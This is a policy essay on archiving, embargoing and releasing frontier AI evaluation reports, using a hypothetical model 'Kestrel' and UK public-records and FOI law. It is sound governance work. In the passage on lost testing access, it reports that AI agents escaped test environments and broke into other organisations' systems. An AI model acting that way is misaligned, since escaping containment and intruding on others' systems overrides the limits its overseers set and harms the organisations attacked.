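| AISI's report on Kestrel | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 20 years, if the department selects it |
| Northmoor's report, given to AISI | AISI's copy probably is | Yes, if AISI uses it for its own work; probably not if AISI only stores it | The same as above for AISI's copy, if it is a public record; none for Northmoor's |
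| Northmoor's report, never shared with government | No | No | No |

The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment in November 2026 would belong in the last row, unless Anthropic had also given it to a public authority.

### What the archive does not accept

The archive could not take the most dangerous pages of even AISI's own report. The UK government classifies its information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Under The National Archives' *Retention* (2016), departments should transfer OFFICIAL records, open or closed, and must keep anything classified SECRET or above. Reviewers go by a record's current sensitivity, not its original marking. AISI could therefore transfer Kestrel's overall finding and score tables but would have to keep the transcripts if it still judged them SECRET.

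Statutory bars, which are laws that forbid the disclosure of particular information, can also keep a record out of the archive. Most apply to the body that collected the information and lapse when the archive takes custody. Some have an expiry date, and a few are permanent and survive the transfer. The National Archives does not collect public records with no defined timeframe for public access, so the department has to keep records under a permanent bar. The archive suggests that those responsible for the law add an end date. A future law that lets AISI demand reports from companies might well include a duty of confidentiality to reassure them. If that duty were permanent and survived transfer, it would keep the reports out of the archive.

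A department that wants to keep a selected record past the 20-year deadline must apply for retention under section 3(4) of the 1958 Act. The independent Advisory Council on National Records and Archives examines the application and advises the Secretary of State responsible for public records, who decides. The Act allows retention if the department needs the record for administrative purposes, or if the record "ought to be retained for any other special reason".

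Administrative grounds cover records still in use, records needed for matters such as legal proceedings, and backlogs the department has not finished reviewing. Approval usually lasts one to five years. Security is one of the special reasons, for which approval can last up to ten years. Government policy reserves the security ground for records that are classified above OFFICIAL and so sensitive that nobody can estimate when they could be released. Kestrel's transcripts could easily qualify, since instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous do not become harmless on a predictable date. When the approval expires, the department must consider whether release would cause actual damage.

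Anyone can still ask the department for a retained record, unless the record belongs to one of the few bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, such as the intelligence agencies. The archive's online catalogue lists retained records that departments have selected for preservation, so researchers can find out that they exist.

Ministers have given blanket approval for retaining some kinds of record, including security and intelligence material and records on the defence uses of atomic energy. A blanket approval for dangerous-capability evaluations would save AISI from listing every report, but AISI would also never have to justify keeping any particular one. Under the guidance on the intelligence approval, though, other departments should still release documents that are no longer sensitive. Blanket approvals do not have to be permanent, and ministers have let several older ones for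 defence records expire.

All of these checks come very late for an AI report. AISI needs no one's approval to keep a report in its own files for the first twenty years. The Advisory Council would not see a retention application for a 2026 report until about 2046, and if the approval lasted ten years, the next review would be in 2056.

For the most hazardous records, the British system leaves custody with the department and gives an outside body a say in how long the department keeps them. An AI scheme could divide the work in the same way but start much sooner. The transcripts might stay in a secure government or company facility, while the custodian kept the rest of the report and had the power to inspect the transcripts on a set date. To check that nobody had altered them in the meantime, the custodian could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters calculated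 from its contents. Any edit would produce a different string, and nobody could work out the contents from the string alone.

### Depositing a report early

A two-year embargo would end long before the transfer deadline, so AISI would have to hand the report over early. Departments can transfer records early, and the archive sometimes has reason to want digital records sooner, because files can become unreadable when a department replaces its computer systems. The archive can also acquire records that are not public records, so Northmoor could offer its internal report. The National Archives recommends that organisations outside the 1958 Act consider depositing their records in a suitable archive.

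Under the ordinary procedure for closed records, the Advisory Council checks the department's case. It can accept the case, ask the department to reconsider the proposed date, or question whether there are grounds for withholding the record at all. The National Archives uses a shorter procedure for non-public records and for records that arrive early and are to stay closed until they become historical. The depositor still has to explain which exemptions apply and why, but one of The National Archives' directors has to agree, and the Council is not involved.

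If AISI transferred its Kestrel report in January 2027 and wanted it closed until January 2029, an archive director would decide whether to allow it. The director might have no way of judging whether results on biological weapons would still be dangerous two years later. The shortest embargoes, on the newest technical material, would get less independent scrutiny than thirty-year-old files on matters such as pension disputes.

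The short procedure does not quite fit a two-year embargo. It is designed for records that are transferred early and stay closed for the full twenty years, and it has no special arrangements for opening a record after two years. If AISI wanted an extension in 2029, it would apply again under the general rule, and the Advisory Council would review the application. It is unclear whether that rule covers a record the Council had no part in closing.

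Northmoor would also have to consider the legal effect of depositing its internal report. If it gave the report to the archive outright, the archive would probably hold it for its own purposes, and anyone could request it under the Freedom of Information Act. A loan under strict conditions might count as mere storage, but then the archive would have little authority to open the report when the embargo ended.

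### What AI laws make companies keep

A company like Northmoor is more likely to face a record-keeping duty under AI law than under the Public Records Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes rules in California and the European Union that refer to safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will identify and control severe risks.

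California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what sort of material it has removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

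This would preserve the missing passages long enough to review them after two years, but the law leaves them with the developer. The redaction rule does not give an outside body a copy or require anyone to reconsider the cuts. After the five years, the developer can delete the material even if no one outside the company has read it. The rule also applies only to documents that the law requires the developer to publish, so it would not protect a full evaluation report that Northmoor had always meant to keep internal.

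New York's legislature originally passed a more demanding version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have required large developers to keep their unredacted safety protocols for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterwards. For the same period, they would have had to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. State officials could have asked to see a protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

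The EU Code of Practice comes closer to providing a custodian. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model, including its evaluations, to the EU AI Office, which regulates general-purpose models. They publish a summary if one is needed, without details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. An outside body therefore has a fuller version than the public. But the AI Office receives these reports to supervise companies, and the Code sets no date for it to decide whether the public can read the rest.

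### Would companies share less?

AISI has been able to test new models because developers have let it. A common-sense objection to compulsory deposit is that developers would refuse access, or hand over less, if every report AISI received went to a custodian who might publish it.

Events in September 2026 showed how easily access can stop. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (ITPro) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI for testing, although it had given similar US organisations access. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. ITPro could not confirm the reason. British officials worried about a broader protectionist turn among American companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety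 review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

AISI had recently published a blog post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, an earlier model, but this is weak evidence that publicity caused the refusal. Anthropic had already admitted that its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, and ITPro does not connect the post to the refusal.

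Later that month, politics became a more likely explanation for some of the lost access. Anthropic and OpenAI launched several new models on 22 September, and the White House reportedly asked both companies not to share them with AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told *Politico* that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". The White House wanted to secure US systems before the models went to partner countries, according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

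If that policy was already in force at the start of September, it might also explain the refusal of Mythos 5.1. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release around then, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account unless US testers had gone first. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

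The dispute therefore confirms that access is voluntary and that a foreign government can interrupt it even when a company is willing to provide it. It is poor evidence of how companies would respond to compulsory deposit, because none of the reports attributes a refusal to fear of publication.

The objection is still plausible on general grounds. Testing by AISI can help a company find problems before release, but deposit would give another organisation a copy of the report and set a date on which someone might decide to publish it. If the duty applied only to reports that reached AISI, Northmoor could avoid it by not sending any, and the report in the second row of the table would then be in the same position as the one in the third.

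However, companies that share reports with AISI already accept much of this risk, because anyone can request AISI's copy, and AISI can refuse only if an exemption applies, such as the one for confidential information. Compulsory deposit would add a second reader and a fixed date for review. If Parliament also blocked requests until that date, as the old thirty-year rule did, some companies' reports might be better protected than they are now.

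A law could stop companies from opting out by requiring anyone who offers a frontier model in the UK to deposit the model's evaluation reports, whether or not AISI had tested it. The deadline could be some months after release. The company would then hand over a finished document about a model already in use, which is a much smaller request than early access to an unreleased model. The delay would also give the US government time to do its own tests, though it might still object if the reports contained details it considered sensitive.

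A legal duty to deposit every report could also make the reports worse, because it gives companies a reason to write fewer of them or to discuss awkward results without recording them. The original New York text specified how much detail a developer had to record about its tests, which would partly address this problem. British legislators would probably need a similar rule.

The custodian could also be outside government, such as a university archive, a charity or an evaluator like METR. Companies might trust it more, especially if they worried about ministers or foreign governments reading their reports. But the Freedom of Information Act can still apply to a custodian outside government. It covers universities, for example, although their records are not public records under the 1958 Act, and the leading case on what it means to hold information was about a university. A company that wanted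 to avoid requests would need a private custodian that was not acting for a public authority.

The public would have no legal right to request the report from a private custodian. Its release would depend on the custodian's contract with the company, and the two could agree to change that contract. The contract could give a third party, such as a regulator, the right to enforce the opening date, but the company would have to agree to that at the start.

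A company could also promise in its published safety framework to deposit its reports. This voluntary promise might be enforceable in California, where SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They also give reasons to doubt that companies would make a firm promise. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found a median score of 18 per cent. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, and some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

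## How long to hold a report and what to publish meanwhile

Once a custodian has the Kestrel report, someone must set a date to review it. The twenty-year period in British law, the obvious one to borrow, would be far too long for most of the report and too short for a few pages.

### Why not twenty years

Ministers chose twenty years for government files, whose closed pages mostly contain personal data. Findings about what an AI model can do go out of date much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6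 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

A lower price does not by itself make a finding about Kestrel safe to publish, because Northmoor can still refuse dangerous requests. Those refusals no longer keep the capability from attackers once an open-weight model matches Kestrel, since anyone can download that model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. The world may then be more dangerous, but an attacker would learn very little from the news that Kestrel has the capability too.

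Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. For general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For cybersecurity, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

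These estimates are rough. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, so companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public but eight to ten where they are private. Dangerous-capability tests are often private, so the longer figure may be the better guide. Even ten months is far shorter than twenty years, so if AISI opened Kestrel's scores in 2047, they would be useful to hardly anyone but historians.

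Correct instructions remain usable after the model that wrote them is replaced. If one of Kestrel's transcripts correctly explains a step in making a biological weapon, the explanation will still work in 2047. The transcript would still be useful once a downloadable model can write the same thing, because experts have already marked the transcripts in the institute's report. A person using the model would have to work out which of its answers were right. We also can't infer the lag in biology from the lag in cybersecurity, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests.

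### Calculating a release date

A simple formula shows how the speed of ageing affects the length of an embargo. Suppose that publishing a passage would at first cause harm worth D₀ a month, and that this harm shrinks at a steady rate d, so that after t years it is D₀e⁻ᵈᵗ. The monthly benefit of having the passage public starts at B₀ and shrinks at a rate b, to B₀e⁻ᵇᵗ. If D₀ is greater than B₀ and d is greater than b, the two become equal at

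t = ln(D₀/B₀) / (d − b)

Each month of publication does more good than harm only after that point. If d is no greater than b, harm never falls below benefit, so the formula gives no release date.

Suppose the harm from publishing the transcripts in which Kestrel helps with a cyberattack starts at eight times the benefit and halves every six months, while the benefit halves every two years. After two years, the harm has halved four times, from 8 to 0.5, and the benefit has halved once, from 1 to 0.5. The two are now equal, so the transcripts are due for release at two years. The formula gives the same result, since ln 8 / (d − b) ≈ 2.08 / (1.39 − 0.35) = 2.

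All of these numbers are invented, and some affect the length of the embargo much more than others. If the harm started at sixteen times the benefit, the embargo would be eight months longer. If the harm halved every year instead of every six months, the embargo would last six years, and if it halved every two years, there would be no release date. A custodian would therefore learn more by measuring how quickly a passage becomes less dangerous than by arguing over how dangerous it was at the start.

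The formula also assumes that harm and benefit accumulate month by month. But an attacker might copy the transcript on the first day and never need the published version again. If all the harm and benefit came at the moment of release, publishing at two years would bring no net gain. With the same numbers, the net gain would be greatest after about three years and four months. The Freedom of Information Act does not allow this extra wait under a qualified exemption, because the authority must disclose once the two interests are equal.

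The table applies the formula to the six parts of the Kestrel report, with the transcripts divided by subject. The numbers are again illustrative, and the benefit halves every two years throughout.

| Part | Harm at the start, compared with benefit | Harm halves every | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall finding | Half | 6 months | At once |
| Score tables | Twice | 6 months | After 8 months |
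| Test questions and method | Four times | Year | After 4 years |
| Cyber transcripts | Eight times | 6 months | After 2 years |
| Biology transcripts | Fifty times | Does not fall | No date |
| Weaknesses in the safeguards | Twenty times | Falls sharply when Northmoor fixes them | Some time after the fix |
| Company information | Four times | 6 months | After 16 months |

The test questions are less dangerous than the cyber transcripts, but they stay closed longer because developers could train on them, and the test would then be of little use. The institute could shorten the wait by publishing questions it no longer uses. For company information, the custodian would have to decide whose harm to count. Northmoor's lost sales would not endanger the public, but helping every rival build stronger models might.

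Real ageing is less regular than this. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If danger fades in the same way, a custodian that extrapolated from the first few months would set the release date too early. Danger can also grow, because a better model might help a beginner follow instructions that only an expert could have used in 2026. The benefit of publishing can grow too, for instance if Kestrel is involved in an accident and investigators need to know what its developer had been told.

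Publishing part of a report may also reveal what is withheld. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight model security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly 1,000 US dollars each. A capable model might likewise use the surrounding passages to reconstruct something a custodian had withheld. Before releasing any part of the Kestrel report, the custodian could give that part to a current model and see how much of the rest it can recover.

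### The case for sharing and the case against

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped to set up ARC Evals (later METR), estimated the starting ratio of harm to benefit for information about what AI models can do. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argued that evaluators should publish their tasks, their results and what they observed models doing well and badly, even if this also attracted more investment in AI. Developers who underestimate a model will protect it too lightly, and governments act mainly when they see evidence of dangerous abilities. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of per cent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from speeding up AI.

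He thought the harm was small for several reasons. People who work with these models already have a good sense of what they can do, so it is mostly everyone else who learns from published results. Those keenest to build bigger models were already short of chips, money and trained staff, so more excitement would not have helped them much.

His other reason concerned agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Companies had invested so little in agents by 2023 that early work would use up easy improvements that someone would otherwise have made later. Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by one day early on would slow it by half a day later. He valued a later day about twice as much as an early one, because AI would be more powerful by then and researchers would be studying its risks much harder. By his estimates, the half day gained later would make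 up for the day lost.

That reasoning is much weaker at the end of 2026. Companies have since invested heavily in agents, so fewer easy improvements are left. If METR is right about how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, the period in which Christiano expected each day to be worth more may also have begun. A disclosure that helps a rival now could use up time that governments and safety researchers need. Anthropic made its redactions that November to prevent this.

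Faster progress strengthens the other side of the argument too, because legislators have less time to find out what models can do. Christiano still seems right about who learns from publication. A health minister would learn a great deal from the sentence "Kestrel gives beginners real help with one stage of a biological attack", while an engineer at a rival company would learn little from it.

Christiano was writing mainly about AI systems escaping human control, so his ratio doesn't account for readers who want to build a weapon. It supports publishing Kestrel's overall finding immediately and its scores soon afterwards, but it doesn't apply to the biology transcripts. He wanted ARC Evals to become more willing to publish transcripts, but he meant records of agents attempting tasks, which can show how a model fails without revealing how to make a pathogen.

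Christiano observed in 2023 that opponents of sharing had mostly not written down their arguments. Besides acceleration, they can point out that a published report cannot be withdrawn, so a custodian in doubt should wait. Christiano rejected waiting as the safe default because keeping the public ignorant of what AI can do might itself lead to catastrophe. Both points have some force. A custodian that waits can still publish later, but that would be too late to inform decisions governments had already made.

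He accepted that a small group should not publish against the prevailing view of the risks. He thought most AI safety researchers favoured sharing, and said he would become more sceptical if he turned out to be wrong about that. An independent custodian would partly meet this concern, because neither the evaluator nor the company could then release a dangerous passage on its own judgement.

### A date or an event

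An embargo can end on a date or when something happens, such as an open-weight model reaching Kestrel's level. Such an event is closely tied to the reason for secrecy. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports a real example. AISI tested both models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public since November, did about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. If AISI had sealed a report on Mythos 5 in June until an open-weight model matched it on these ranges, the embargo would have ended after about six months. A one-year term would have kept the report closed until the following June.

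However, somebody has to decide whether the event has happened, and the answer depends on the test. In July, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on short cyber tasks but nearly seven months behind on the ranges. A company that wanted to delay release could insist on whichever test gave the longer lag. The custodian would have to name the test when it set the embargo, and someone would have to keep running it. AISI already runs such tests for cyberattacks. If nobody ran them for biology, a report might stay closed long after open-weight models had caught up.

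An event that ends an embargo can also come too late. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A hospital's security team needs to know what Kestrel can do before criminals can download an equally capable model. If the embargo ended only when such a model became available, the team would have no time left to prepare. Selected defenders would need the report earlier, under the kind of restricted access that the Frontier Model Forum proposes for its second tier.

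A date is cruder, but anyone can see when it has passed. The custodian could combine the two for Kestrel's cyber results, reviewing the results after a year or when an open-weight model matches Kestrel on a named test, whichever comes first. The date would guarantee a review even if nobody ran the test. Such a match should not lead to automatic release of the biology transcripts, because they would remain dangerous.

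### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers who find flaws in software have faced the same choice for years. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the software's maker and waits a set time before telling everyone else. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used products, used to give companies 90 days to fix a flaw. If a company fixed it in that time, the team waited up to 30 more days for users to install the fix, so the publication date depended partly on whether the company met the deadline.

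On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced this system with a fixed 90-day term. It will publish the details of a flaw on day 90 whether or not the company has fixed it. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the example of a company that fixes a flaw on day 47, where the details still come out on day 90. The term will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

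Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI had undermined the old arrangement. Attackers now find flaws faster, so there is a greater chance that one of them already knows about a flaw that Project Zero is keeping quiet. They can also work back from a fix to the flaw almost immediately, so the extra 30 days served little purpose. Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, so it could no longer negotiate with each company over whether a flaw was really fixed. It will still keep track of fixes, but they will not affect the date.

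Companies persuaded Project Zero to shorten the term gradually. They argued that a sudden change would expose users while companies were still learning to work faster, and that some might give up on a deadline they thought impossible. They also feared that staff would fix Project Zero's discoveries before worse flaws that had no deadline.

Project Zero does not give companies more time to fix more serious flaws. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's seriousness affects the damage it can do but not the chance that attackers will find it. This policy may be consistent with the formula, even though the formula sets a longer embargo for greater harm. The main benefit of a disclosure deadline is that it makes the company fix the flaw sooner, and that benefit also grows with the flaw's seriousness, so the ratio of harm to benefit may hardly change.

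The same reasoning applies to the weakness in Kestrel's safeguards that Northmoor has not yet fixed. Northmoor can do something about it, and a firm date would give Northmoor a reason to hurry. The Frontier Model Forum's suggestion of about twelve months for vulnerabilities is four times Project Zero's current term and will be about twelve times Project Zero's term by 2028. Flaws in a model's safeguards may be harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software, but attackers can look for them with the same AI tools, so a year seems too long.

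A deadline for automatic publication does not work for the biology transcripts. Northmoor can improve Kestrel's refusals but cannot make a pathogen harmless, so the deadline would not put pressure on anyone who could remove the danger. Automatic publication would be reckless, and someone should instead be required to reread the transcripts when the term ends.

Project Zero allows a few departures from its timetable. It publishes after seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, and it can publish at once if the details are already public or the company asks it to. It may delay if publication would probably cause very widespread harm that a delay would help to prevent. It has granted five exceptions in twelve years, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and records each one publicly. A custodian could also publish a list of its extensions, so that outsiders could see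 whether they were becoming routine.

### What to publish on the first day

Project Zero also tells the public that a flaw exists before it reveals what the flaw is. Willis (2025) announced that the team would publish the company's name, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw to the company. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists these details in a public table. One entry shows a flaw in part of Apple's macOS, reported on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Attackers learn that a flaw exists, but this hardly helps them in a product that large.

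The National Archives does something similar for closed and retained records. Their catalogue entries normally give a reference, a title and a range of dates. If the title would reveal something sensitive, the archive can close the description as well. Under its guidance, departments can also withhold their reasons for closure from the public if those are sensitive.

An entry published on the first day for the Kestrel report might look like this. The dates come from the invented numbers above, counted from January 2027, with 90 days for the weaknesses.

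| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | AISI's evaluation of Northmoor's Kestrel for biological and cyber risks, completed December 2026 |
| Custodian | Name of the body, date of deposit and where to send requests |
| Overall finding | With safeguards off, Kestrel gives a beginner real help with one stage of a biological attack; with them on, it nearly always refuses |
| Reasons for closure | Transcripts and weaknesses could help attackers; test questions would lose their value; company information is commercially sensitive |
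| Review dates | Weaknesses, April 2027; scores, September 2027; company information, May 2028; all transcripts, January 2029; test questions and method, January 2031 |

This entry lists a review date for the biology transcripts, even though the formula gives no release date for them. Without a review date, outsiders couldn't tell whether the custodian had considered the transcripts again or forgotten them.

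The entry should include the overall finding, although an archive's catalogue normally would not. A policymaker can act on the finding immediately, and it adds little to what an attacker could learn by trying the model. Without it, some people would assume that Kestrel had passed.

The British government might object even to this entry, since it refuses to say which models AISI is testing. But the entry would appear only when a report was complete, so it would not reveal tests in progress, and if every report had one, its existence would not suggest a bad result. If the subject of a test was itself secret, the custodian could still publish a closed description showing only a reference number, the custodian and the review date. The custodian would have to decide which subjects qualified before seeing any results, because otherwise readers could infer a bad result from a closed description.

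Readers would also need to know that the report released in 2029 was the one AISI had finished in 2026. The custodian could show this with the report's cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. SHA-256, a widely used hashing method, produces 64 characters from a file of any length. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

On the first day, the custodian would calculate the report's hash and publish it in the catalogue entry. Newspapers, libraries and other archives would copy the entry, so that nobody could replace the hash later without being noticed. When the custodian released the report, any reader could run the file through SHA-256 and compare the result with the published hash. If they matched, the file would be identical to the one deposited.

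Because the parts of the Kestrel report would open at different times, each would need its own hash. An outsider could work out the contents of a very short part, such as a score out of 200, by calculating the hash of every possible score and seeing which one matched. To prevent this, the custodian would add a long random number to each part before calculating its hash, and release the number with the text.

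Redactions cause more trouble, because removing even one name from a transcript changes its hash. The custodian could hash each page separately, so that readers could check the pages it had not redacted. It would also have to keep the original files, even if it converted them to a newer format for readers, because conversion changes the hash too.

Hash methods can also fail over time. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older method. A dishonest author could create a similar pair of reports, deposit one and later produce the other. For material that might stay closed for decades, the custodian should publish hashes made by two different methods, and add a hash made by a newer method before either becomes unreliable.

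A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since the custodian published the hash. If Northmoor had deleted an embarrassing result from its report before depositing it, the hashes would still match.

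## Testing lab material against the exemptions

A matching hash proves that the custodian has kept the right file, but someone still has to decide whether the public may read it. Under the British model, that decision depends on the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, and anyone can test a report against them as soon as it exists.

Suppose a journalist asks the Cabinet Office in January 2027 for the whole of AISI's report on Kestrel. Officials would have little direct guidance, because the ICO does not appear to have ruled on a request for an AISI evaluation. People have used the Act to ask about AISI's other work. *FOI2024-00412* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), records that the department, which then ran AISI, released some information about an AISI conference in San Francisco. The nearest precedents for the Kestrel report are decisions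 about nuclear technology, online disinformation, AI pilots and research grants.

The table lists the exemptions that could matter. The end dates assume that AISI finished the report in December 2026 and added nothing to the file afterwards. They come from *Part VI Historical records and records in Public Record Office*, the part of the Act on older records, as amended by *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, Schedule 7* (2010). Parliament cut the age of a historical record to twenty years but left the commercial exemption at thirty.

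| Exemption | What the authority must show | Type | Ends | Part of the Kestrel report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future publication (22) | It already planned to publish this information, and waiting is reasonable | Qualified | On publication, or when the report is a historical record at the archive | Score tables, if AISI has committed to publishing them |
| Continuing research (22A) | Disclosure would, or would be likely to, harm unfinished research or related interests | Qualified | When the research is over and the planned reports are out | Test questions and method |
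| Security bodies (23) | A listed security body supplied the information, or it relates to one | Absolute, but qualified for a historical record at the archive | No date | Any test that an intelligence agency helped to write |
| National security (24) | Withholding is reasonably necessary to safeguard national security | Qualified | No date | Biology and cyber transcripts |
| Law enforcement (31) | Disclosure would, or would be likely to, harm the prevention of crime or a similar interest | Qualified | End of 2126 | Cyber transcripts, unfixed weakness |
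| Government policy (35) | The information relates to making or developing policy | Qualified | End of 2046 | Overall finding |
| Conduct of public affairs (36) | A minister reasonably believes that disclosure would, or would be likely to, inhibit frank advice or otherwise harm public affairs | Qualified | End of 2046 | Score tables |
| Health and safety (38) | Disclosure would, or would be likely to, endanger someone | Qualified | No date | Biology transcripts |
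| Confidence (41) | Someone else provided the information and could win a claim for breach of confidence | Absolute | No date | Company information |
| Commercial interests (43) | The information is a trade secret, or disclosure would, or would be likely to, harm someone's commercial interests | Qualified | End of 2056 | Company information |
| Statutory bar (44) | Another law forbids disclosure | Absolute | No date in this Act | Probably none |

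The end dates are outer limits, and a prejudice-based exemption may stop applying decades earlier. But when one exemption ends, the Cabinet Office can still rely on any other that covers the same page.

### How likely the harm must be

Many of these exemptions depend on whether disclosure "would, or would be likely to" cause a particular harm, which lawyers call prejudice. The leading authority is *Hogan*, a tribunal decision from October 2006. According to the Information Rights Tribunal's summary, Oxford City Council had refused to release its vehicles' identification numbers because criminals might use them to give other vehicles a false identity.

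*The prejudice test*, the ICO's current guidance, draws three steps from *Hogan*. The authority first identifies the interest that the exemption protects, since harm to any other interest does not count. It then shows that the harm would be real and that disclosure would cause it. Finally, it decides how likely the harm is. "Would" means more likely than not. "Would be likely to" allows a lower probability but still requires a "real and significant risk", not just a remote possibility. The ICO gives no percentage for this lower limit.

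A transcript in which Kestrel helps with a cyberattack easily qualifies for the exemption protecting the prevention of crime, because a criminal could follow the steps. Any one reader is very unlikely to do so, but the ICO accepts that a small chance can add up if the opportunity arises often enough. If one reader in 10,000 would misuse the transcript and 20,000 people read it, the chance that at least one misuses it is about 86 per cent.

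The law enforcement exemption fits the score tables less well. In one case the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham refused to publish its detailed rules on which illegally parked cars it towed, fearing that drivers would exploit them. The tribunal found no evidence that drivers would take the risk. Drivers could already guess much of the policy from what the council had published, and knowing all of it might deter some of them. Likewise, an attacker can learn roughly how good Kestrel is at hacking by using it, and the scores might prompt hospitals to improve their defences.

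The ICO expects a logical connection between the information and the harm. A bare assertion is not enough, but the ICO doesn't ask for concrete proof, because nobody can prove what would happen after a disclosure. In 2025, a tribunal applied a similar standard in a case about government use of AI. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, had refused to confirm whether it held information about its use of generative AI. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* reports that the tribunal thought the harm speculative and found that the public interest in transparency outweighed it. If someone used the Act to ask which models AISI was testing, the government would need a better answer than the one Narayan gave Parliament.

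Northmoor might also argue that the public would misunderstand the finding, because it depends on a version of Kestrel without safeguards. The ICO generally rejects this kind of argument. When the Food Standards Agency withheld a review of safe cooking temperatures for burgers on similar grounds, the ICO replied that the agency could publish an explanation alongside the review.

Officials must assess the harm as it stands when they reply to the request, normally within 20 working days, so a judgement AISI made in December 2026 would not settle a request made in 2029. Under a fixed-term embargo, the custodian instead sets the expiry date on the first day by predicting how long the harm will last, and keeps to that date even if the prediction turns out to be too cautious.

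### Does an embargo count as a plan to publish?

Section 22 appears to provide a legal basis for an embargo. The ICO's *Information intended for future publication and research information (sections 22 and 22A)* (2024) explains that an authority does not need a fixed publication date, but must have decided to publish before the request arrived. In one case, the ICO accepted that a university could refuse to release a PhD thesis it had agreed to keep closed until a book based on it came out.

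The section 22 exemption does not cover a plan to review material and then decide whether to publish it. A public authority refused to release prison information about several notorious murderers because it intended to review the papers and transfer them to The National Archives. The ICO ruled that section 22 did not apply because the authority could not say which papers it would publish.

This is a serious problem for a scheme in which a custodian reviews a report when the embargo ends. In the illustrative catalogue entry, the Kestrel scores come up for review in September 2027. Section 22 could cover them until then if AISI had promised to publish them that month, but not if the custodian had promised only to reconsider them. The exemption therefore supports automatic release, which suits the scores, but not the reviews that the hazardous pages need. Parliament would have to create a new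 exemption to protect a report until its review.

Even a firm plan to publish may not be enough to justify withholding material under section 22. The Department for Work and Pensions tried to use the exemption to withhold a list of AI tools that it planned to publish on a government transparency website. The ICO (2025) rejected this and ordered the department to release the part of the list it had not yet published. Under the ICO's guidance, the case for early disclosure is often stronger when publication is far off. An embargo on Kestrel's test questions until 2031 would therefore be harder to defend than one lasting eight months. If AISI decided to leave a passage out of the published version, section 22 would no longer cover it.

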